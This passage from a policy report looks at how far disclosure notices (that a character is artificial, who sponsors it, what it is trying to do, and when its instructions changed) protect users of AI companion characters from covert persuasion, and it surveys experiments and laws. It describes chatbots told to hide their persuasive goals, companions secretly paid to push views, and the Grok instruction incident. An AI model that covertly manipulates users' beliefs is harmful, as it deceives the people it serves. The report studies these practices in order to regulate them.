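It is practical for providers to publish counts of conversations by topic. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis of 250,000 American conversations with its assistant, Claude, from a week in September 2026, which found that 0.51 per cent concerned elections or voting. A companion's provider could count conversations about vaccines or political parties in the same way, but it would also have to record whether the user or the character raised the subject.

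Full exports can expose private details about people who never consented to share them. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026), a study of donated ChatGPT histories, warned participants that their conversations might leak, and edited quotations to remove details such as places. Daniel could accept that risk for himself, but no one would ask the cousin whose son had a seizure.

Holdout surveys are the only measure in the table that could show a change in belief, but they would also create a list of what named users think about politics or health. An outside body could keep the answers and give the provider only group averages. A regulator could start with the record of instructions and the test accounts, which place almost no burden on users, and ask for a survey only if these revealed a message.

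## Disclosure: what experiments show and what the rules require

Regulators can learn what a character is doing from records and test accounts. Disclosure informs users as well, so that they can decide how far to trust the character. Most current rules on AI characters require operators to disclose that a character is artificial, but in experiments that information has barely changed how much people are persuaded. Warning people that a chatbot may be trying to persuade them has worked better, cutting the persuasive effect of a single conversation by about half.

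### Four different notices

Suppose a vaccine manufacturer starts paying Lena's operator in the sixth month of Daniel's conversations with her, and the operator instructs her to encourage vaccination. Daniel could receive any of four notices.

| Notice | What Daniel would read |
|---|---|
| Artificiality | Lena is an AI, not a person. |
| Sponsor | A vaccine manufacturer pays Lena's operator. |
| Purpose | Lena has instructions to encourage you to vaccinate your daughter. |
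| Change | Lena's operator added vaccination to her instructions on 3 June. |

An operator can have a purpose without a sponsor, for example if a company's owner wants to promote his own politics. Daniel signed up for an AI companion, so he learns nothing new from the artificiality notice, but he has no way of discovering the other three facts himself.

### Telling people that the speaker is artificial

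In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) had 1,601 Americans read an AI-written argument for one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some readers that an expert AI had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and gave the rest no label. The arguments moved support by an average of 9.74 points out of 100. Readers who saw the AI label moved 0.11 points more than those who saw no label (interval −1.73 to 1.96) and about one point less than those who saw the human label, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only older readers reacted worse to the AI label than to the human one.

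The result is much the same when people can argue back. In *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) had 955 people discuss a conspiracy theory or another doubtful belief they held with GPT-4o. They told some participants that they were talking to an AI and others that it was an "expert". In *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies*, Dolan (2025) reports that belief in conspiracy theories fell by about 12 points and other doubtful beliefs by about 6, whichever description people had heard. In the "expert" group, 45 per cent later described the speaker as human.

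In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) tested a label of the kind European law now encourages. They had 1,500 UK adults chat about a policy with a chatbot that was campaigning for it. One group saw an "AI-generated" label before the conversation and a banner throughout. Support for the policy rose by 13.1 points in that group, compared with 12.6 points without the label. The researchers could rule out a labeling effect of more than 3.7 points in either direction.

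The label may have failed partly because it was redundant, since at least 98 per cent of people in every group knew they were talking to an AI. That cannot be the whole explanation, because a label also made no difference in the experiment by Gallegos and colleagues, where only 31 per cent of readers shown no label thought an AI had written the argument. People seem to have responded mainly to the arguments themselves.

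Labels affect what people think of a source more than what they do with its content. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of earlier experiments, describes one in which people judged arguments less persuasive when the researchers credited them to an AI instead of a human. In another, learning that an AI had written some advice made its source seem less competent, but people were just as willing to use or share the advice. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) finds the same pattern in more recent work, with disclosure changing people's opinion of AI-generated content more readily than what they choose or share.

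A label might matter more for an AI influencer whose followers believe she is real. Emily Hart's admirers thought they were following a nurse, and she appealed to them partly because they believed she was a real woman who shared their politics. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr note that their results do not show whether labels are useful in social media feeds, where people may not know who or what produced a post. The experiments on labelled arguments also last only a few minutes, so they cannot show what happens when followers learn after months that a persona is artificial.

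### Naming whoever pays

Research on advertising gives better reason to expect a sponsor notice to work. A 2020 meta-analysis by Martin Eisend, Eva van Reijmersdal, Sophie Boerman and Farid Tarrahi found that disclosing sponsorship helped people recognise advertising, made them more resistant to it and made them like the brand less. In a 2014 experiment with sponsored television content, Boerman, van Reijmersdal and Peter Neijens found that viewers became more critical if the notice appeared before or during the sponsored material, but not if it appeared afterwards.

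In an experiment by Salvi and colleagues, a sponsorship notice did not significantly reduce how often people chose the e-books a chatbot was promoting. Participants in one condition read a warning that the chatbot would promote some products, and each of those products carried a "Sponsored" label. Of these participants, 55.5 per cent chose a sponsored book, compared with 61.2 per cent of people who received the same sales pitch without any notice. The standard errors are compatible with anything from a reduction of about 12 percentage points to a slight increase, so the notice may have helped somewhat, but it clearly left most of the chatbot's influence in place.

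Telling people about the sponsorship afterwards did little more. Salvi and colleagues let participants exchange their book for a dollar, then revealed which books were sponsored and offered the exchange again. The share who kept their book fell by about 5 points in the groups that had heard a sales pitch. It fell just as much among people who had seen the labels all along, which suggests that many of them had not taken in what the labels meant.

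Opinions may be easier to protect than shopping choices, because people are motivated to defend their opinions. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, tested something close to a sponsor notice for a political opinion. One warning said that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party the reader opposed, and included a photograph of OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party. It reduced ChatGPT's persuasive effect by 28 per cent. A milder version without the photograph reduced the effect by 23 per cent. A message about bias in general, which added that AI companies try to correct it, produced a smaller reduction.

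Neither message mentioned a payment, and both concerned parties that participants already disliked. A notice that a vaccine manufacturer pays for Lena might have a similar effect on Daniel, who already distrusts the vaccine. A respected sponsor might have the opposite effect. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* describes an experiment in which people preferred vaccine messages attributed to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention over those attributed to an AI.

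Users can also try to remove a sponsor's influence themselves. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reports that adding a short instruction to a request stopped 12 language models from favouring sponsored products. The exception was harmful sponsored products, for which educating users is not enough, according to the paper. The researchers tested the models, not human shoppers. The method also requires users to suspect a sponsor and want a comparison, and someone chatting with a friendly character about her day would have no reason to ask for one.

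### Revealing the aim

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr gave another group the same AI label and the chatbot's actual instructions. These participants could read which policy it would argue for, that it would use facts and evidence, and that it was supposed to hide its goal. Their support rose by only 6.3 points, half as much as among participants who saw no notice. The estimated effect was in the same direction for all 60 policies.

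People who read the instructions argued back more and rated the chatbot as more manipulative and colder, but they were hardly any angrier. They wrote slightly more messages, so the notice did not work by making them give up. However, everyone had to exchange at least two messages. In ordinary use, some people would read such a notice and not reply, which would reduce a campaign's influence further.

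A notice from an honest operator might have a smaller effect. Learning that a chatbot was instructed to hide its goal is itself a reason for suspicion, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cannot separate the effect of this from the effect of learning the goal. A health service that openly uses a character to encourage vaccination would have no such instruction to disclose.

In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand achieved a similar reduction with much less information. Their warning explained that people can instruct language models to persuade or manipulate, and that such models may present only one side of an issue. They tested it in two experiments with 3,208 Americans, one on housing policy and one on 15 political questions. On average, warnings reduced attitude change by 48 per cent (interval 37 to 60).

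The absolute reductions were small because the conversations had not moved people far. The general warning reduced the shift by 1.8 points in the housing experiment and by 3.2 points in the second experiment, where the result narrowly missed statistical significance. Some people in the second experiment also learned which side the chatbot would take. For them, the shift fell by 3.5 points, which was not detectably more than with the general warning alone.

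A short statement that a chatbot may be trying to persuade people therefore seems to provide much of the protection, and the exact instructions may add little. This also helps explain why the message about bias in general had less effect in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment. That message described a flaw companies were trying to fix, whereas Orchinik and Rand's message described something a company might do on purpose.

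But everyone who read Orchinik and Rand's warning started a political conversation almost immediately. If Daniel read it when he signed up, he would probably not be thinking of it six months later when Lena mentioned her son's vaccination. A purpose notice at that moment would remind him, without casting suspicion on characters that have no message to deliver.

There is less evidence on telling audiences the purpose of a drama. The pooled analysis that Green and Appel describe found that people resisted stories less than other messages, even when the persuasive intent was obvious. None of the field trials of serials told half the audience the purpose and kept it from the rest. Disclosing the purpose might therefore reduce the influence of a companion that makes its case through an invented cousin less than it reduced the campaigning chatbot's, but this is a guess.

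Even a fully disclosed argument could be more persuasive than covert remarks. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, one open argument about basic income moved people's views by 0.36 SD. If a purpose notice halved that effect, 0.18 SD would remain, about five times the effect of eight weeks of covert remarks. The notice might reduce the effect by less than half, because many people had already realised that the open chat was meant to persuade them. Disclosure would give Daniel a fairer chance to resist, but an operator with good arguments could still change many minds.

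### Announcing a change of instructions

No participants in these experiments were told that a familiar chatbot's instructions had changed. The case for notifying users of such changes rests on incidents like Grok's sudden remarks about "white genocide". xAI, which makes Grok, blamed an unauthorised change to the chatbot's instructions and began publishing those instructions online.

Grok's remarks were so out of place that users noticed them without being told. Lena, however, has always talked about her son, and could plausibly have mentioned his vaccinations anyway. A published record would let a journalist or a parents' group see that the subject was new, even if Daniel never looked at the record.

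A company can change a character's behaviour without changing its instructions, by retraining the model, changing the sources it searches or editing the notes it keeps on each user. *Sensed but Not Told* raises a similar problem with systems that read a person's physical reactions, where a notice may reveal the tactic but not when or how the system adapted a particular reply. Daniel could likewise learn that Lena favours vaccination without learning that the software chose her story about seizures because of his cousin.

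### Repeated notices and attached users

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr warn that purpose notices may lose their effect as people get used to them. Participants in their study and in Orchinik and Rand's saw a notice in only one conversation, but users of an AI companion could see the same notice for years.

How often Daniel saw a notice would depend on what triggered it. If Lena's operator displayed an artificiality notice once a day, he would see it about 180 times in six months of nightly conversations. If a purpose notice appeared only when Lena raised her subject, and she did so in 3.4 per cent of conversations, as Velez and colleagues' assistant did, he would see it about six times. He seems less likely to start ignoring a notice he sees six times than one he sees 180 times, though a character that could choose when to raise its subject might do so more often.

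Notices might also upset people. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* describes an opinion paper by Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, published in February 2026. They argue that people in relationships with chatbots already know their companions are not human and grow attached anyway. They warn that telling an isolated person that their only source of support is not human may make that person feel more alone and, in extreme cases, contribute to suicidal thoughts.

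They also suggest that reminders could deepen attachment. Some people confide in a chatbot because they know that, unlike a classmate, it will not judge or tease them, and confiding makes people feel closer. PsyPost's *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* offers a little evidence against this. It reports that people revealed more to a chatbot that researchers had introduced as human, but only 22 people took part.

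Other researchers want clearer notices. *The Rise of AI Companions* recommends that chatbots that encourage users to confide in them say explicitly that they are not people, have no feelings and cannot replace human care. Kirk and colleagues' trial partly supports this, since a month with a warm chatbot left people slightly more inclined to believe that AI is conscious. Knowing that Lena is an AI would not stop Daniel from believing that she is hurt when he ignores her.

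Laestadius and Campos-Castillo call for research on when to send reminders and when to pause them, not for abandoning them. They also want to find the best wording (Michigan State University, 2026). Their objection is much weaker for purpose notices, which would tell people something they do not know and would not repeatedly question the value of their relationship. A character should not try to change the mind of a user who is too distressed to receive a purpose notice.

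### What current rules require

Most disclosure rules written for AI characters are about telling users that the character is artificial. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025), in force since 5 November 2025, requires operators to notify users that they are not communicating with a human. Operators must give this notice at the start of an interaction, though they need not do so more than once a day, and repeat it at least every three hours while the interaction continues. California's SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, requires a notice if a reasonable person could mistake the companion for a human. If operators know that a user is a minor, they must give the notice regardless, and by default repeat it every three hours.

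Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers*, found that all twelve state laws then enacted require notice that the companion is artificial. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. Washington's law goes furthest, requiring providers to prevent a companion from expressly telling any user that it is human.

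New York has also passed a much stricter law for minors, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026) reported its enactment on 28 October. LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* counts 12 categories of prohibited features. The bill, New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026), bars companions from suggesting that they are human, expressing personal opinions, making emotional appeals or implying a personal relationship with a minor. It also bars them from using personal matters that the minor shared more than 12 hours earlier. A version of Lena for teenagers could not give them a personal opinion on a vaccine or use a worry about it that they shared last week.

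Another New York law requires disclosure of AI-generated people, which it calls synthetic performers, in advertisements. The penalty for failing to disclose them is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one (New York State Senate, 2025). According to Croke Fairchild's *New York’s Synthetic Performer Disclosure Law is Now in Effect* (2026), the duty has applied since 9 June 2026 to advertisements for property or services, even if they are not otherwise misleading. Hunton's *New York Enacts Law Regulating the Use of AI Generated "Synthetic Performers"* notes that audio-only advertisements are exempt. The law would cover an AI influencer's advertisement for a skin cream but not posts giving her views on immigration.

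In the European Union, Article 50 of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. Providers must ensure that people are told they are interacting with an AI no later than the first interaction, unless this is obvious. The law therefore does not require a new notice when an operator introduces a persuasive message in the sixth month of contact. Article 50 also requires labels on deepfakes, a requirement that would cover many realistic images of AI influencers.

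Article 5 of the same Act has applied since February 2025. It bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to substantially distort people's behaviour, and systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic circumstances. Both bans apply only if the system causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. A companion that secretly talked a user out of cancer treatment might therefore break Article 5, but one that secretly favoured basic income probably would not.

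China's internet regulator published draft rules for human-like AI services in December 2025. The rules would require providers to tell users prominently that they are interacting with an AI, and to show a pop-up reminder to anyone who seems too dependent on it. After two hours of continuous use, another pop-up would suggest a break. The rules would also bar providers from using emotional manipulation to lead users into unreasonable decisions.

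Sponsor notices come mainly from older advertising rules. The US Federal Trade Commission's Endorsement Guides, revised in 2023, call for endorsers to disclose any connection with a seller that their audience would not expect and that could affect how it judges the endorsement. The guides apply to AI influencers because they cover endorsers who only appear to be people, but they concern products and services. The Communications Act requires American radio and television stations to announce who paid for sponsored material when they broadcast it. A companion app is not a broadcaster, so that rule would require a station to name the sponsor of a storyline in a television drama but would not require the app to name the sponsor of the same storyline in Lena's conversations.

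The European Union's regulation on political advertising is the closest existing model for a purpose notice, though it does not govern AI chatbots. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr explain that the regulation requires a label on political advertisements, the sponsor's name and, if the advertiser used personal data to choose its audience, the logic behind that choice.

| Rule | Status | Artificiality | Sponsor | Purpose | Change |
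|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York companion law | In force | Yes | No | No | No |
| California SB 243 | In force | If users could be misled; always for known minors | No | No | No |
| New York law on minors' companions | From January 2027 | Bans claims to be human | No | Bans personal opinions instead | No |
| New York synthetic-performer law | In force | In advertisements | No | No | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | In force | Unless obvious | No | No | No |
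| EU AI Act, Article 5 | In force | No | No | Bans some harmful manipulation instead | No |
| EU political advertising regulation | In force | No | Yes | Partly, through the label | No |
| China's rules on human-like AI | Draft of December 2025 | Yes | No | No | No |
| US Endorsement Guides | Revised in 2023 | No | For products and services | No | No |
| US broadcast sponsorship rule | In force | No | On radio and television | No | No |

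Most of these laws require a notice that an AI character is artificial, which is the disclosure with the least effect on persuasion in experiments. The notice has other uses, such as preventing fraud and romantic deception. But Lena's operator could comply with New York's companion law without telling Daniel that anyone had paid for her to discuss vaccines.

### Notices the evidence would support

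A better system would combine the sponsor and purpose notices and show them when a character starts discussing the sponsored subject. When Lena first mentioned the vaccine, the operator would show Daniel a notice, separate from her messages, naming the manufacturer and explaining that she has instructions to encourage vaccination. The research on sponsored television supports this timing.

Operators already have most of the technology needed to attach a notice when a character raises its subject. Velez and colleagues used a second model to screen their assistant's remarks about basic income, and an operator could use a similar model to detect when a notice is needed. The model would miss some remarks and flag others wrongly, so a permanent disclosure in the character's profile would be a useful backup.

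| Proposal | What researchers have tested | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|
| General warning that chatbots may try to persuade | Effect on one conversation straight afterwards | Effect months after sign-up |
| Purpose notice when a character raises its subject | Notice before and during one conversation with an unfamiliar chatbot | Repeated notices; attached users; role-play and stories |
| Sponsor's name in the same notice | Advertising and a choice of book | A companion's opinions on health or politics |
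| Public log of changed instructions | Nothing | Whether anyone would read it, and whether it would deter operators |
| No artificiality reminders during emotional conversations | Nothing | Whether this reduces distress |

A public log would list each new subject an operator told a character to promote, with the date and the sponsor. The log could state that Lena now encourages vaccination without revealing the wording of her instructions, which companies may claim as a trade secret. Instructions that change only a character's tone would not need an entry.

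Disclosure depends on honest reporting by operators. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr note that a purpose notice can itself mislead, and argue that such notices should be binding and open to audit. An operator who wanted to persuade people secretly would not display one. A legal duty to disclose would still help, because an auditor who found a hidden message would have evidence of a violation, whereas today the same message might be legal.

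The next experiment should test the purpose notice in a long relationship. The tap-water trial could add a group in which Lena delivers the same message, with the notice each time. If the message changed beliefs as much as it did without the notice, familiarity would have cancelled the notice's protection. If many users left, the notice would have reduced the operator's influence in a way that single-conversation experiments cannot measure.

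### Free speech, fiction and public health

American courts would treat any duty to display a notice as compelled speech. In *Zauderer* (1985), the Supreme Court allowed states to make advertisers include factual, uncontroversial information. A notice that a character is artificial fits that description fairly well, as does a sponsor's name. A notice that a character is trying to change someone's politics is easier to challenge, particularly if nobody paid for the message. In *McIntyre* (1995), the Court struck down an Ohio law against anonymous campaign leaflets. Someone who writes a character with strong opinions for Character.AI looks more like a pamphleteer than an advertiser.

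A rule could avoid much of this conflict by covering only paid messages and messages a company adds to its own characters. New York's law for minors is probably more open to challenge, because it forbids companions to express opinions at all. The Business Council's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, written about an earlier draft, objected that the bill was too broad and would deprive minors of useful educational and research tools. Nelson Mullins' *New York Laws Raise the Bar in Addressing AI Safety* describes a presidential order that set up a task force to contest state AI laws, partly on free-speech grounds.

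Writers object that a notice in the middle of a scene breaks the story, and that a character who holds an opinion is not necessarily promoting it. A user who asks for a cruel mafia boss does not need a warning that the character approves of violence. Article 50 of the EU AI Act partly accommodates this by letting creators of evidently artistic or fictional deepfakes disclose them in a way that does not spoil the work. For persuasion, disclosure should depend on whether the operator or a sponsor wants the user to adopt the character's opinion. If so, calling the character fictional is not enough, because Green and Brock found that a story generally influenced readers as much when it was labelled fiction as when it was labelled fact.

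Public-health campaigns have the most to lose from purpose notices, which weaken true messages as well as false ones. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, participants were being talked out of economic misconceptions, and 34.4 per cent of those who saw no warning reversed their view, compared with 22.1 per cent of those who saw the strongest warning. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found that people who read the chatbot's instructions thought the campaign's methods less acceptable and favoured tougher penalties for it. A health ministry that used Lena to promote measles vaccination and disclosed its purpose could persuade fewer parents and damage its reputation.

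An exemption for good causes would require someone to decide which causes are good, and a government could use it to hide its own propaganda. A health ministry could also disclose its campaign and still persuade some parents. About half the effect remained after disclosure in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, and parents may trust a ministry more than an unnamed campaign. If the ministry hid a vaccine campaign in a companion app instead, a parent who found out might doubt everything else it had told them.
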